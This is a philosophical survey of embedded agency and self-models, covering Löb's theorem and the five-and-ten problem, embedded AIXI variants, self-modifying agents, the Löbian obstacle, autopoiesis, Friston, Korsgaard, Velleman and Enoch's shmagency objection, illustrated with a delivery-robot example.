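This agent looks certain to take the ten, but if it searches for long enough it takes the five. The reason is a theorem published by the logician Löb in 1955. If we write □P for "P is provable", the theorem is

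$$\Box(\Box P \to P)\to \Box P$$

If a system can prove that a proof of P would imply P, it can prove P. Let P be the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Then the agent finds the proof and takes the five.
2. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the ten, and logic counts an "if" sentence with a false condition as true, so the second half is true as well.
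3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this much by studying its own program.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it would be worth nothing, which is true only because the agent rejects it. More thinking does not correct this mistake. AIXI avoids it by never predicting its own next action. An embedded agent therefore needs a self-model that still lets it evaluate options it will not take.

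### Orseau and Ring's embedded agents

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed "space-time embedded intelligence", a framework in which the environment runs the agent. According to *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014), they wanted a more realistic theory than AIXI, which assumes perfect memory, enormous computing resources and an agent that cannot modify itself.

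Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, explains how the framework works. At each step the environment may turn the agent into a different agent, so the framework does not need separate actions and observations. What remains is a sequence of agents $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3$ and so on. The value of the sequence up to time $t$ is

$$v(\pi_{1:t})=\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid \pi_{1:t})\big[\gamma_{t+1}\,u(\pi_{1:t+1})+v(\pi_{1:t+1})\big]$$

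Here $\rho$ is the probability that the environment produces the agent $\pi_{t+1}$ next, $u$ is the utility of the sequence including that agent, and $\gamma$ is the weight given to that moment. The best agent is the starting program with the highest value among those that fit in the available memory.

Suppose engineers can install either a fast program or a careful one in robot 17, and only tomorrow matters. With the fast program, the robot has a 0.6 chance of still working tomorrow, and a working robot is worth 10. With the careful program, it has a 0.9 chance of still working, and a working robot is worth 8. If a wreck is worth nothing, the expected values are 6 for the fast program and 7.2 for the careful one, so the engineers should install the careful one. The anvil problem does not arise, because the calculation includes a wreck as one of the things the robot can become.

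But the engineers make this calculation, and the careful program itself could be a few fixed rules that don't describe robot 17. Demski and Garrabrant similarly object that the approach relies on a kind of superintelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it. The framework therefore gives a standard for judging embedded agents, but it doesn't show that a good agent must model itself.

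It also gives no method for working out $\rho$, as Orseau and Ring acknowledged. In its most extreme version, the agent is only a collection of bits in the environment's memory, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this version assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

Orseau and Ring also studied environments that can rewrite an agent's memory, and concluded that the agent cannot always tell whether its memory has been changed. Hibbard suggests giving the agent a small secure memory for cryptographic keys, which it could use to check the rest of its memory for tampering. To protect that secure memory deliberately, the agent would need to represent where it keeps its records and which of them it can trust.

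### Hibbard's self-modeling agents

Hibbard's own proposal puts the self-model inside the agent. He starts from a weakness of ordinary look-ahead, which evaluates imagined futures with the predictor and set of actions the agent has now. Suppose a robot could install a second processor. To evaluate that action by look-ahead, it would have to work out with one processor what it would compute with two, while the world kept changing. Damage causes a similar problem, because this look-ahead cannot describe a later robot that predicts less well.

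In Hibbard's solution, the agent learns from its own record how its actions have affected its later success. For each past action, it adds up the utilities that followed, giving less weight to later ones, and scales up the total to compensate for the record's limited length. Suppose the weight halves at each step. The robot once added a processor and then scored 3 and 6, which gives that action a value of (3 + ½ × 6)/(1 − ¼) = 8. Another time, it carried on as before and scored 3 and 3, which gives a value of 6.

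The agent uses many such cases to find the most probable program that would generate these values from its actions. It uses the program to predict the value of each available action and takes the one with the highest predicted value. It never has to simulate its improved self. Hibbard compares this to Ferreira's (2013) finding that a chess program's playing strength depends in a roughly regular way on how many moves ahead it searches. Someone who knows this relationship can estimate how well a deeper-searching program will play before anyone builds it.

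Hibbard argues that his self-model is not circular, because an agent with limited history and resources learns only an approximate model of itself, as it does of its environment. Such a model also fits the limit on size, since a summary of how well the robot does after certain actions takes far less memory than a description of the whole robot. However, the summary comes from the robot's past, which includes dents and flat batteries but never its own destruction, so the robot has to extrapolate from milder accidents to avoid the crate.

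The same record can reveal that somebody is predicting the agent. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so a player who can predict the opponent always wins. Hibbard adds "choose at random" to the agent's actions, and the agent learns its value as it does for any other action. If heads and tails have both been losing, the agent can learn to choose at random, and with equal chances of each it will win half its games on average.

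### One model for percepts and actions

Hibbard's agent keeps the model of its own success apart from its model of the environment. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use a single model for both the agent and its surroundings. Where AIXI's hypotheses predict only percepts, meaning observations and rewards, theirs are "universes", each of which also assigns probabilities to the agent's actions. The agent does not know which universe $\lambda$ it is in, so it gives each one a weight $w$. If $h$ is the history so far, $a$ the next action and $e$ the next percept, the agent makes two predictions:

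$$\rho(a\mid h)=\sum_{\lambda}w(\lambda\mid h)\,\lambda(a\mid h)$$

$$\rho(e\mid h,a)=\sum_{\lambda}w(\lambda\mid h,a)\,\lambda(e\mid h,a)$$

The first is the probability that the agent will take action $a$, and Meulemans and colleagues call it the self-model. The second is the probability of percept $e$ after that action, and they call it the environment model. Between the two predictions, the agent revises its weights:

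$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}$$

After acting, the agent gives more weight to universes that made the action likely and less to those that made it unlikely. Its action is therefore evidence about which universe it is in, including parts of that universe the action does not affect.

For example, suppose technicians tuned robot 17's planner to suit its campus, but the robot does not know which of two campuses it is on. On the first, the footbridge is usually closed, so the technicians tuned the planner to tend to avoid it. On the second, it is usually open, so they tuned the planner to favor it.

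| | First universe | Second universe |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the robot takes the footbridge | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability that the footbridge is open | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Weight before the robot acts | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight if the robot takes the footbridge | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With the original weights, the footbridge has a 0.45 chance of being open. If the robot supposes that it takes the footbridge, the chance rises to 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.6. An open footbridge is worth 10, a closed one is worth 0, and the road is worth 5. If the act counts as evidence, the footbridge scores 6 and the robot takes it. Otherwise the footbridge scores 4.5, so the robot takes the road.

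Meulemans and colleagues deliberately treat the act as evidence, which agrees with Jeffrey's reading of expected utility. They reject a causal alternative in which the agent revises its weights only after percepts, partly because today's large AI models also learn conditional probabilities from records of actions and observations. Another reason is that treating the act as evidence allows agents that run similar decision procedures to cooperate.

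If the robot takes the footbridge because of this calculation, its choice may no longer reflect how the technicians tuned it, and so may be weak evidence about the bridge. How good the evidence is depends on whether the universes correctly describe how the robot makes decisions.

When it plans, Meulemans and colleagues' ideal agent, the embedded Bayes-optimal agent, replaces its self-model's prediction $\rho(a\mid h)$ with a candidate policy. It searches for the policy that brings the most reward over an unlimited future. The universes' descriptions of its behaviour still affect the result, because they determine how each action changes the universes' weights. The mixture must give every action a probability above zero, because conditioning on an action with zero probability produces the 0/0 of the five-and-ten problem.

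Agents that plan a limited number of steps ahead do use the self-model. A one-step planner compares its available actions and assumes that afterwards it will behave as its self-model predicts. If robot 17 considers a long trip, it can predict that it will turn back once its charge falls below 15 per cent, and count the failed delivery against the trip.

A planner that looks $k$ steps ahead chooses the best actions for those steps and uses its self-model to predict its actions after that. As its record grows, the self-model learns that the agent plans $k$ steps ahead. Planning $k$ steps and then relying on that prediction is like planning $2k$ steps, and the effective horizon keeps growing in this way. Under some further assumptions, Meulemans and colleagues show that this planner approaches unlimited planning for any $k$.

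In this framework, an agent whose planning has no limit can plan without predicting its own actions. Limited agents, which include every real machine, use self-prediction to make up for planning they cannot do. The ideal agent has a disadvantage in the harder version of the anvil problem. It assumes the best policy at every later step, so it cannot allow for a damaged future self that tips parcels into the river. A one-step planner can allow for this if its universes include that kind of damage.

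Having a self-model does not by itself make an agent embedded. In 2023, Catt and colleagues described Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions but keeps these predictions separate from its hypotheses about the environment. It therefore treats its actions as evidence only about itself. If robot 17 worked like this, it would learn from taking the footbridge that it tends to take footbridges, but not whether this one was open.

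The agent's predictions are guaranteed to become accurate only if it gives some weight to the true hypothesis about the universe, which contains the agent itself. This is hard because an agent that reasons over a class of hypotheses is often too complex to belong to that class. Wyeth and Hutter examined an agent with this problem, Joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's method directly to the combined sequence of actions and percepts.

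Wyeth and Hutter tested Joint AIXI on an environment that returns each action as the next percept, and proved that for some sequences of actions its predictor never reliably learns this rule. These sequences are uncomputable and chosen to make the predictor fail, so Joint AIXI might never produce one. They also proved that the predictor can learn any deterministic environment if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Meulemans and colleagues solve the missing-hypothesis problem with a predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can query. They prove that such a predictor exists, but that does not mean we can build one.

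### Self-modification and the 2001 claim

An agent that can rewrite its own program may use its self-model both to predict what it will do and to decide what it will become. Yudkowsky discussed this in 2001, under the heading "Equivalence of Self and Self-Image", for a "seed AI" designed to understand and improve itself, with full access to its own source code. If such an AI comes to believe that some goal ought to have a desirability of 28, it can set that value in its code. He concluded that the AI's beliefs about its design and the design itself are in some sense interchangeable.

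This is the basis of his claim that a design feature survives rewriting only if the AI's self-image describes and justifies it. Suppose a programmer replaces a seed AI's fast sorting algorithm with a slow one. The AI will switch back once it notices. Even if the programmer also erases its memory of the fast algorithm, the AI will eventually find the best one it can. It can recover a lost feature in this way only if the feature serves its goals.

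Yudkowsky's example of the second kind is special code that makes the AI believe the sky is green and ignore all contrary evidence. A young AI would go on believing it, but a mature AI that can examine its own beliefs would notice the anomaly and remove it. He limits the claim to mature AIs and allows that a justification may at first be only "the programmers say so".

The claim is plausible for an AI that reviews all of its code and deletes whatever it cannot justify. But a more conservative AI could leave unexplained code alone unless it found something better. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, analyses an agent of roughly this kind. At each step it chooses an action and the policy it will use next, and it changes policy only if the new one is strictly better according to its present utility function. Hibbard proves that the agent never changes its policy. A strictly better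 policy would have to make a better choice of action and next policy at some later point, but the present policy by definition already makes the best choice at every point.

The agent therefore keeps its utility function without needing a written reason for it. The proof assumes that the agent has enough resources for the calculation and that the environment cannot read or alter its program. An embedded agent can rely on neither assumption. Hibbard adds that a model of its own implementation would help the agent judge changes to its hardware.

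Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine applies a similar test through proof. The program searches for rewrites of itself, including rewrites of its utility function, and switches to a new version only after proving that the new version has a strictly higher value under its current utility function. It needs a formal description of its own code to prove anything about a rewrite, so this design depends on a self-model. It also depends on the agent being able to trust its own proofs.

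### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose robot 17 performs an action only if it can prove from T, a fixed set of axioms and rules, that the action is safe. It is about to install a successor that will follow the same policy with the same T. The successor will meet situations that robot 17 has not foreseen, so robot 17 cannot check the successor's actions one by one and needs a general reason to trust it.

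1. The successor will perform an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, robot 17 needs the principle "if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe", for every action.
3. Robot 17 relies only on what T proves, so T has to prove this principle.
4. Let S be the sentence "driving off the footbridge is safe". One case of the principle is □S → S. By Löb's theorem, if T proves □S → S, then T proves S.
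5. The same reasoning works for any other action. T would therefore prove that every action is safe.

Robot 17 cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does unless T proves the principle, but if T does prove it, T's proofs of safety cannot be trusted. The same problem arises if robot 17 leaves its program unchanged, because it also needs the principle to trust its own proofs tomorrow. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor would need still weaker axioms for the next version, so each generation would reason worse than the last.

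Trusting a future self without a reason leads to the opposite failure, which Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. Suppose the robot has to replace a worn tyre at some point and trusts that it will do so tomorrow. It can then put off the job today, and since it will reason the same way tomorrow, it never replaces the tyre.

Demski and Garrabrant describe the aim as trusting a future self's intelligence without predicting exactly what it will do. For example, a driver plans her route to a new city but leaves the details to her later self. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff produced some limited models of such trust in 2013. By 2019, according to Demski and Garrabrant, the results covered only restricted decision procedures, such as accepting any option above a threshold.

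Other work has agents predict their own behaviour with probabilities instead of proofs. Under the assumptions of Meulemans and colleagues, an agent's forecasts of its own behaviour become accurate as its record grows, and it never has to prove that its reasoning is sound. The agent can use these forecasts in planning, but they do not certify a new design with no record. Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how the version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles would handle repeated self-improvement, since it already has unlimited computing power.

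### What these self-models contain

The proposals differ in what the agent represents about itself.

| Agent | What it represents about itself | How it uses this |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and Ring's agent | Whatever its designer put in, possibly nothing | Depends on the design |
| Hibbard's self-modeling agent | How its past actions affected its later success | To judge upgrades, damage and random choices |
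| Meulemans and colleagues' one-step planner | The actions it will probably take | To estimate what will follow from its present choice |
| Gödel machine | Its program and possible rewrites of it | To prove that a rewrite is better |
| Yudkowsky's seed AI | Its design features and the reasons for them | To decide which features to keep |

Some of these agents also have self-locating information, but it is built in. Hibbard's formulas and those of Meulemans and colleagues keep a separate place for the agent's own actions, so the agent never has to work out which actions are its own, as Emmy might. Demski and Garrabrant mention a proposal by Rob Bensinger in which the agent represents what it knows by introspection, what it believes about the universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two.

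None of the agents needs a self-concept. An agent may have records of what it did, but it does not have to regard any of its actions as an achievement or a disgrace, or think of itself as having a character or moral worth. Yudkowsky's seed AI comes closest to having a self-concept, because it has reasons for being the way it is. If robot 17 were a seed AI, its self-image might include punctuality as a feature worth keeping, because punctual robots deliver more parcels. If a less punctual design delivered more, robot 17 would adopt it without feeling that it had let itself down.

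## The view that agency consists in maintaining a self

Robot 17 would give up its punctuality for a design that delivered more parcels, and it would destroy itself in the underpass if robot 23 could finish the job. On a third view, this is a reason to doubt that robot 17 is an agent at all, because being an agent means maintaining oneself as a particular self. Robot 17 also relies on engineers to build, charge and mend it. The self is an organism that produces its own boundary in the biological version of this view, and a person who unifies herself through her choices in the philosophical version.

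### Autopoiesis

In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, the Chilean biologists Maturana and Varela (1980) concluded that all living things share a way of being organized, not a special substance or force. They called it *autopoiesis*, from the Greek words for "self" and "making".

An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components, which in turn keep regenerating the network and set its boundary in space. In a bacterium, for example, enzymes make the molecules of the membrane, the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to react, and the reactions lead to more enzymes. The bacterium may replace all its molecules, but it remains the same bacterium as long as this cycle continues.

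A car's parts also work together, but a factory made them, and driving the car does not make any more. Maturana and Varela call a machine *allopoietic* if it produces something other than itself. Robot 17 is allopoietic because it produces deliveries. Bich and Arnellos argue in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology* that autopoiesis necessarily involves instability as well as self-production. An engineer can switch robot 17 off on Friday and find it intact on Monday, but an active cell that stopped all its chemistry would normally fall apart.

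Maturana and Varela argue that purpose is something people bring in when they describe a machine to one another, and that it is not part of the machine's organization. They regard living things as machines, so this applies to bacteria as well as cars, and survival is not the bacterium's own goal. An autopoietic system therefore maintains a self without having a purpose of its own, let alone a picture of itself.

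The definition does not mention any particular chemicals. *Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974) had already illustrated it with a computer simulation of a minimal case. In his preface to the 1980 book, the cyberneticist Stafford Beer claimed that firms, universities and countries are also autopoietic, because they survive even when their appearance and apparent purpose change completely. Maturana and Varela left open whether human societies are biological systems.

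### From self-production to agency

Maturana and Varela were defining life. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, use a similar idea to define agency. Part of their argument is about where an agent ends and its surroundings begin:

1. An agent does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment.
2. It must therefore be distinct from its environment.
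3. If an observer has to draw the line between them, we also need to explain what makes the observer distinct from her own environment.
4. If another observer has to draw that line, the explanation never ends.
5. So an agent must distinguish itself from its environment through its own activity.

A desk, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues think people often call a robot an agent for equally superficial reasons: its parts are fastened together, and its designer likes what it does.

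An agent must also be the source of its own activity, though it doesn't have to supply all the energy. The wind carries a gliding bird, but the bird steers with slight movements of its wings. Finally, an agent must regulate its activity according to a norm. Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as an autonomous organization that regulates its exchanges with its environment and helps sustain itself by doing so. A bacterium swimming towards food fits this definition well because the swimming can go well or badly for the bacterium itself, whereas a late parcel is bad only for the people waiting for it.

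Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things, and *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces it from self-sustaining protocells up to human autonomy. The argument about observers does not fully support its conclusion. It shows that observers cannot have drawn every boundary, but they may have drawn some. If everybody left the campus and the robots kept running, robot 17 would still turn to the footbridge when a fallen tree blocked the road. So robot 17 may not be an agent in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense, but it is an optimizer that plans.

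### How cells form a larger self

The biologist Michael Levin starts from goals instead of boundaries. By a goal he means what an engineer would mean, a state that a system works to reach and returns to after a disturbance. The argument of Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, is roughly this:

1. The parts that work together towards a goal make up one individual, or self.
2. Cells that exchange signals can work together towards goals much larger than a cell, such as the shape of a face.
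3. So cells that exchange signals in this way make up a larger self.
4. If a cell loses the signals, it goes back to pursuing the goals of a single cell, and its self shrinks.

Levin supports the claim about large goals with experiments on development. When researchers displaced tadpoles' eyes and jaws, the organs moved along unusual paths and stopped once they had formed a largely normal frog's face. A salamander's tail grafted onto the animal's side slowly turns into a limb. Groups of cells can also decide as a unit. When experimenters interfere with the signals that distinguish an embryo's left from its right, each side may take on the wrong identity at random, but all the cells on that side take on the same one.

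Many of these signals are electrical and pass through *gap junctions*, channels that connect neighbouring cells directly. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* compares this connection to a regulated fusion, in which a cell takes on physiological information from its neighbours. A cell in the middle of a tissue can then respond to events at the edge. Levin describes a self's reach as its "cognitive light cone", the region of space and time whose events it can measure and try to affect. A tick's region is tiny. A dog's is larger, but nobody can get a dog to care about what will happen in two weeks, whereas a person can care about what happens after her death.

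On this account, cancer is a shrinking of the self. A cell that loses contact with its neighbours treats the rest of the body as surroundings to exploit. Levin insists that the cell is no more selfish than before, because healthy cells also work only for themselves, but the self they work for is larger. He cites experiments in which researchers made pigment cells spread like a cancer in genetically normal tadpoles just by changing the voltage of certain cells. Changing the voltage in the other direction prevented human cancer genes from producing tumours.

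These experiments are good evidence that electrical signals affect which goals cells pursue, but they do not show that "self" is the right word for a group of cells with a goal. Levin says we should judge such metaphors by whether they improve prediction and control. He also uses the word so broadly that forty delivery robots that share a map and divide up the parcels would count as one self, even if none of them represented the fleet. In *Bioelectric networks*, Levin (2023) similarly describes a person as a collective of cells with goals and memories that no single cell has.

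If every group of parts with a common goal is a self, then every optimizer with parts is a self by definition. This doesn't settle whether it has a self-image. Levin says that the edge of the light cone is also the boundary of the self-model in advanced agents, which suggests that simpler selves can exist without a self-model.

### Acting among rivals

Another argument for the biological version is about what it takes to act well in hostile surroundings. Predators and prey try to predict and mislead each other, as do competing traders, so a plan that works today may fail tomorrow because an opponent has learned it. The argument concerns machines as much as animals:

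1. In such surroundings, an agent must keep changing what it does, often quickly.
2. Thinking takes time and energy, so the agent must decide what to think about and when to stop.
3. This requires something that bears the costs of thinking and weighs them against the benefits.
4. A capable mind has many parts that compete with one another, and it needs a lasting structure that makes them cooperate.
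5. So an agent that acts reliably in such surroundings must actively maintain a self distinct from them.

The claim about competing parts draws on economics. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because it is costly to arrange every piece of work through a separate market bargain. A self might likewise spare its parts from constant bargaining. The origin of bodies offers another parallel. Fields and Levin (2019), in *Somatic multicellularity as a satisficing solution to the prediction-error minimization problem*, propose that a cell can make its environment more predictable by surrounding itself with copies of itself that do not reproduce. In their model, bodies can arise when these copies protect the parent cell from lethal threats.

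Limited resources are a weak reason to think an optimizer needs a self. A chess program playing against the clock has to decide how long to think about each move, but it can do this with a number for the seconds left and a rule for spending them. It loses if it runs out of time, but it does not have to treat the loss as its own. An optimizer also doesn't need a self to deal with an opponent who predicts well. Hibbard's agent could learn to choose at random in matching pennies using only a record of how its choices had turned out.

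The point about coordination is more convincing, since a machine whose parts work against one another will not steer anything for long. But someone else can coordinate them. Engineers can repair robot 17 every night, and the university will keep buying whichever model delivers the most parcels, even if that model never defends itself. The argument works best for agents that have to last without outside help. An AI system that ran its own computers, paid its own bills and competed with others like it would have to do much of its own maintenance.

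### Friston's viruses and vegans

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has a much more general theory of self-maintenance. He also draws a line between things that merely maintain themselves and things that could be self-conscious. Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, gives an argument that we can set out as follows:

1. Anything that lasts as a recognizable thing keeps returning to a small set of states.
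2. It therefore tends to move towards states that are probable for it, and away from improbable ones.
3. This is mathematically equivalent to gathering evidence for a model, so we can describe the thing as gathering evidence for its own existence.
4. Some things also choose between actions by predicting what would follow from each. They need a model that extends into the future.
5. Only things of this kind could be self-conscious.

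Friston contrasts a drop of oil in water, which somebody could measure repeatedly, with a drop of ink, which soon disperses and leaves nothing to measure. Living things are like the oil, though they return to their states by much more complicated routes. For example, Friston gets up, drinks coffee and goes to work, and he attends midnight mass every Christmas.

He measures how improbable a state is by its *surprise*, which is

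$$\text{surprise}(s)=-\log_2 p(s)$$

if we measure it in bits. Here $p(s)$ is the probability of finding the thing in state $s$. Suppose a lizard spends half its time warm, a quarter cool, an eighth cold and an eighth wet. Being warm then has a surprise of 1 bit, being cool 2 bits, and being cold or wet 3 bits. If it stays under a stone, it will certainly be cool, which gives an expected surprise of 2 bits. If it goes out onto a rock, it has a 3/4 chance of being warm and a 1/4 chance of being wet, which gives 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.5 bits. A lizard that minimized expected surprise would go out.

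This has the same form as an expected-utility calculation where each outcome's utility is minus its surprise. Friston says that expected surprise also includes the value of information, such as the value of turning on the light in a dark room.

Friston concludes that a vegan could be self-conscious and a virus could not, because the vegan can imagine several futures and pick one. A virus, like natural selection, reduces surprise without comparing possible futures. He adds that self-consciousness requires a model that distinguishes self from other, which a creature could learn by living among others like itself.

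Friston gives a short proof that such creatures will choose the action with the least expected surprise. Existing entails minimizing surprise, he says, so a system that chose otherwise could not exist. But robot 17 has chosen to wade into the underpass, and it still exists while wading in. The proof shows at most that systems that choose this way do not last.

It is also unclear how much of a self his condition about the future requires. AIXI meets that condition by predicting what will follow from each of its actions, although its hypotheses contain no description of the process that chooses the actions. Any need for a self-image must therefore come mostly from the distinction between self and other. If Friston is right, a virus can maintain itself without making this distinction, so maintaining a self does not require a self-image.

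### Maintaining a self without representing it

A bacterium, for example, repairs its membrane without a representation of the membrane. It can also find food by comparing the current concentration of a nutrient with the concentration a moment ago, which requires a brief memory of its surroundings but no description of itself.

Daniel Dennett thought that the same was true of some animals. He said that a hermit crab's organization implies a shell, but that the crab does not represent itself as having one. Wotton (2024), in *The Philosopher and the Beetle*, quotes this remark and argues that a popular theory of the brain contradicts it. On this theory, called *predictive processing*, an animal predicts its sensations and acts or revises its model to reduce the errors. It pays attention by giving more weight to errors that seem reliable. Wotton's argument is:

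1. An animal that acts needs information about its own body, such as where its mouth is relative to its food.
2. That information can be wrong, so the animal will sometimes make errors in predicting its own body.
3. If it can pay attention, it can give extra weight to the reliable errors of this kind.
4. To do so is to represent itself explicitly.

If this is right, even a beetle that can pay attention has an explicit self-representation. Wotton treats the result as surprising and leaves open whether to accept it. We could instead reject the theory of attention, or deny that every self-organizing system works by predictive processing.

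The argument also concerns a modest kind of self-image. A beetle that tracks the angle of its own leg has self-locating information and perhaps a small self-model, but it need not have any view of its character. The argument doesn't show that a bacterium has a self-image unless the bacterium can pay attention in Wotton's sense, so it remains a good example of something that maintains itself without representing itself.

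Robot 17 is an example of the reverse. It can predict its own battery level, but it treats survival only as a means to delivering parcels. An optimizer whose only goal was to shut itself down safely would be an even clearer case. It could study its own circuits, compare several plans, and correct for anything that got in the way of shutting down.

A defender of the biological version could reply that the self extends beyond the individual. A honeybee that dies when it stings may be helping to maintain its colony, and robot 17 may be part of a fleet that survives the underpass. This is a fair point about bees and fleets, but if the last delivery robot on Earth destroyed itself to deliver the last parcel, no larger self would survive, and the robot would still have chosen its route by comparing the alternatives.

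Some of this disagreement is about the word "agent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard conception that explains action through intentions, but says that beings incapable of intentional action seem capable of genuine agency. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that starting from human intentional action makes simpler forms of agency hard to explain. Starting from bacteria has the opposite problem, because a planner that relies on others for its maintenance can then seem less like an agent than a cell that cannot plan.

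For agents in general, the biological version shows only that something must keep an agent working for as long as it acts, which may be the agent itself, an engineer or luck. It shows more about agents that have to support themselves, as organisms do. They must maintain a working boundary or they will soon stop acting, though they don't need a self-concept to maintain it.

### Korsgaard on constituting oneself

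The philosopher Christine Korsgaard begins with human action. *Korsgaard's Constitutivism Reframed* (Berdini) discusses her theory of agency as part of *constitutivism*, the attempt to derive standards for action from what action is. By analogy, a house is a shelter, so one with a leaking roof falls short as a house.

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argues that an action has to come from the agent as a whole, and not from some force inside her. She borrows a comparison from Plato between a person and a city. If one Spartan attacks an Athenian, it does not follow that Sparta has gone to war. Sparta acts only when its citizens act under its constitution. In outline, her argument about people is:

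1. A movement is a person's action only if it comes from her as a whole.
2. A self-conscious person can notice an impulse and ask whether to act on it, so she needs a principle for deciding.
3. If her principle applied only to this one occasion, nothing would distinguish her choice from the victory of her strongest impulse.
4. She therefore needs a principle that she is prepared to apply to other occasions, and she has to identify with it as her own.
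5. By choosing in this way, she makes herself into a unified agent who can be the source of the movement.
6. So to act is to constitute oneself.

Suppose a nurse at the end of a long shift wants to go home when a patient calls for help. She asks whether being tired is a good enough reason to leave. If she stays because that is what a nurse should do, she acts on what Korsgaard calls a *practical identity*, a description under which she values herself. A practical identity is a self-concept in the full sense, and it is close to what Bernard Williams had in mind when he wrote about integrity.

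The nurse seems to need a self before she can make one. Korsgaard answers that living things are always in this position. A giraffe constantly makes itself into a giraffe by eating leaves and turning them into more giraffe, and nobody thinks it must be a finished giraffe first. A person similarly keeps making herself into the person she is. Korsgaard's view is very close to autopoiesis, except that a person maintains herself partly by choosing principles.

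Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that every agent has a self-concept, because the need for a chosen principle comes from self-consciousness. Korsgaard allows that other animals act, guided by instincts as people are guided by principles. A spider can go after a moth without asking whether hunger is a good reason to hunt.

The argument for general principles also leaves room for machines without a self-concept. Robot 17 applies the same utility function to every delivery, so its choices are not a series of unrelated impulses. But it does not identify with the function, and it has no practical identity that a bad choice could threaten. Korsgaard could reasonably say that robot 17 therefore does not act in the way a person does, but it would still be optimizing.

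Korsgaard's account seems to fit hard choices like the nurse's better than it fits habits, since a person hardly needs to choose a principle every time she scratches her nose.

### Velleman on making sense to oneself

David Velleman gives the self a different job. At the beginning of *Practical Reflection* (1989), he describes someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly realizes that he doesn't know what he is doing. He stops until he remembers where he was going. Velleman thinks that this reveals a wish that is normally at work in the background, the wish to understand what one is doing. His argument, which he developed over several books, is roughly:

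1. People want to understand their own behaviour.
2. A person can satisfy this wish by doing what makes sense to her, given what she believes about her motives, habits and circumstances.
3. The wish therefore adds its weight to whichever option makes the most sense.
4. In doing so, it plays the part we expect the agent herself to play, which is to consider her other motives and settle which of them will prevail.
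5. So to act as a full agent is to aim at making sense to oneself.

In *How We Get Along* (2009), Velleman compares a person to an actor who improvises the part of himself. The actor has real motives, and he also tries to do what his character would do, so his self-image is partly a forecast that he makes true by acting on it. Unlike the robot that always avoided its predicted route, Velleman's agent tends to do what he predicts, which makes it easier for him to predict himself.

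We can add this aim to an expected-utility calculation. In the second version of robot 17's choice of route, the footbridge scored 4.4 and the road scored 4. Suppose robot 17 has described itself as a robot that takes the road, and acting as it expects is worth an extra 0.5. The road now scores 4.5, so robot 17 takes it. It needs a self-model to choose, but it does not need to think that taking the road makes it a better robot.

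The example also shows that an optimizer doesn't need this aim. Without the extra 0.5, robot 17 still compares the routes and takes the footbridge. Velleman could reply that it is then merely pursuing goals, which he distinguishes from full agency. His argument is more plausible as an account of what people add to the pursuit of goals than of what every planner needs. It also depends on how strongly and how often people want to understand themselves, which one man's hesitation on Fifth Avenue cannot establish.

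### The shmagency objection

David Enoch's "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) raises an objection to both Korsgaard and Velleman. Suppose they are right that nobody counts as an agent without aiming at self-constitution or self-understanding. Enoch imagines someone who replies that she is happy to be a *shmagent*, who is very like an agent but lacks that aim. His argument is:

1. Suppose that having a certain aim is part of what it is to be an agent.
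2. It follows that anyone without the aim is not an agent.
3. It does not follow that anyone has a reason to be an agent instead of a shmagent.
4. So the definition of agency does not by itself give anyone a reason to pursue the aim.

In chess, for example, perhaps nobody is really playing unless she is trying to checkmate her opponent. Someone who moves the pieces according to the rules just to make pretty patterns can accept this and carry on. To show that she ought to try for checkmate, we would need to show that she has a reason to play chess.

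The usual reply is that people cannot give up agency as they can give up chess. Korsgaard says that human beings are condemned to choice and action, since even deciding to do nothing is a choice. Luca Ferrero (2009) adds that agency differs from other activities because anyone who considers whether to take part in it is already exercising it. Velleman argues that reasons exist only for those who have the aim that makes someone an agent, so nobody can ask for a reason to become an agent without already being one.

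Enoch returned to the objection in "Shmagency Revisited" (2011) and was not persuaded by the replies. He argued that someone who could never stop playing chess could still wonder whether she had any reason to win, so being unable to escape an aim doesn't show that she has reason to pursue it. This seems right about chess. But when she wonders about chess, she can appeal to reasons from the rest of her life, and it is less clear what she could appeal to if she tried to question all her aims as an agent at once. The replies therefore have some force against a person who asks for reasons.

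Another difficulty is that a shmagent would sometimes act differently from other people, if Velleman is right that the wish for self-understanding, which she lacks, affects what people do. She might keep walking up Fifth Avenue after forgetting why. Others could then recognize her as a shmagent by her conduct, though she could still reach most of her goals.

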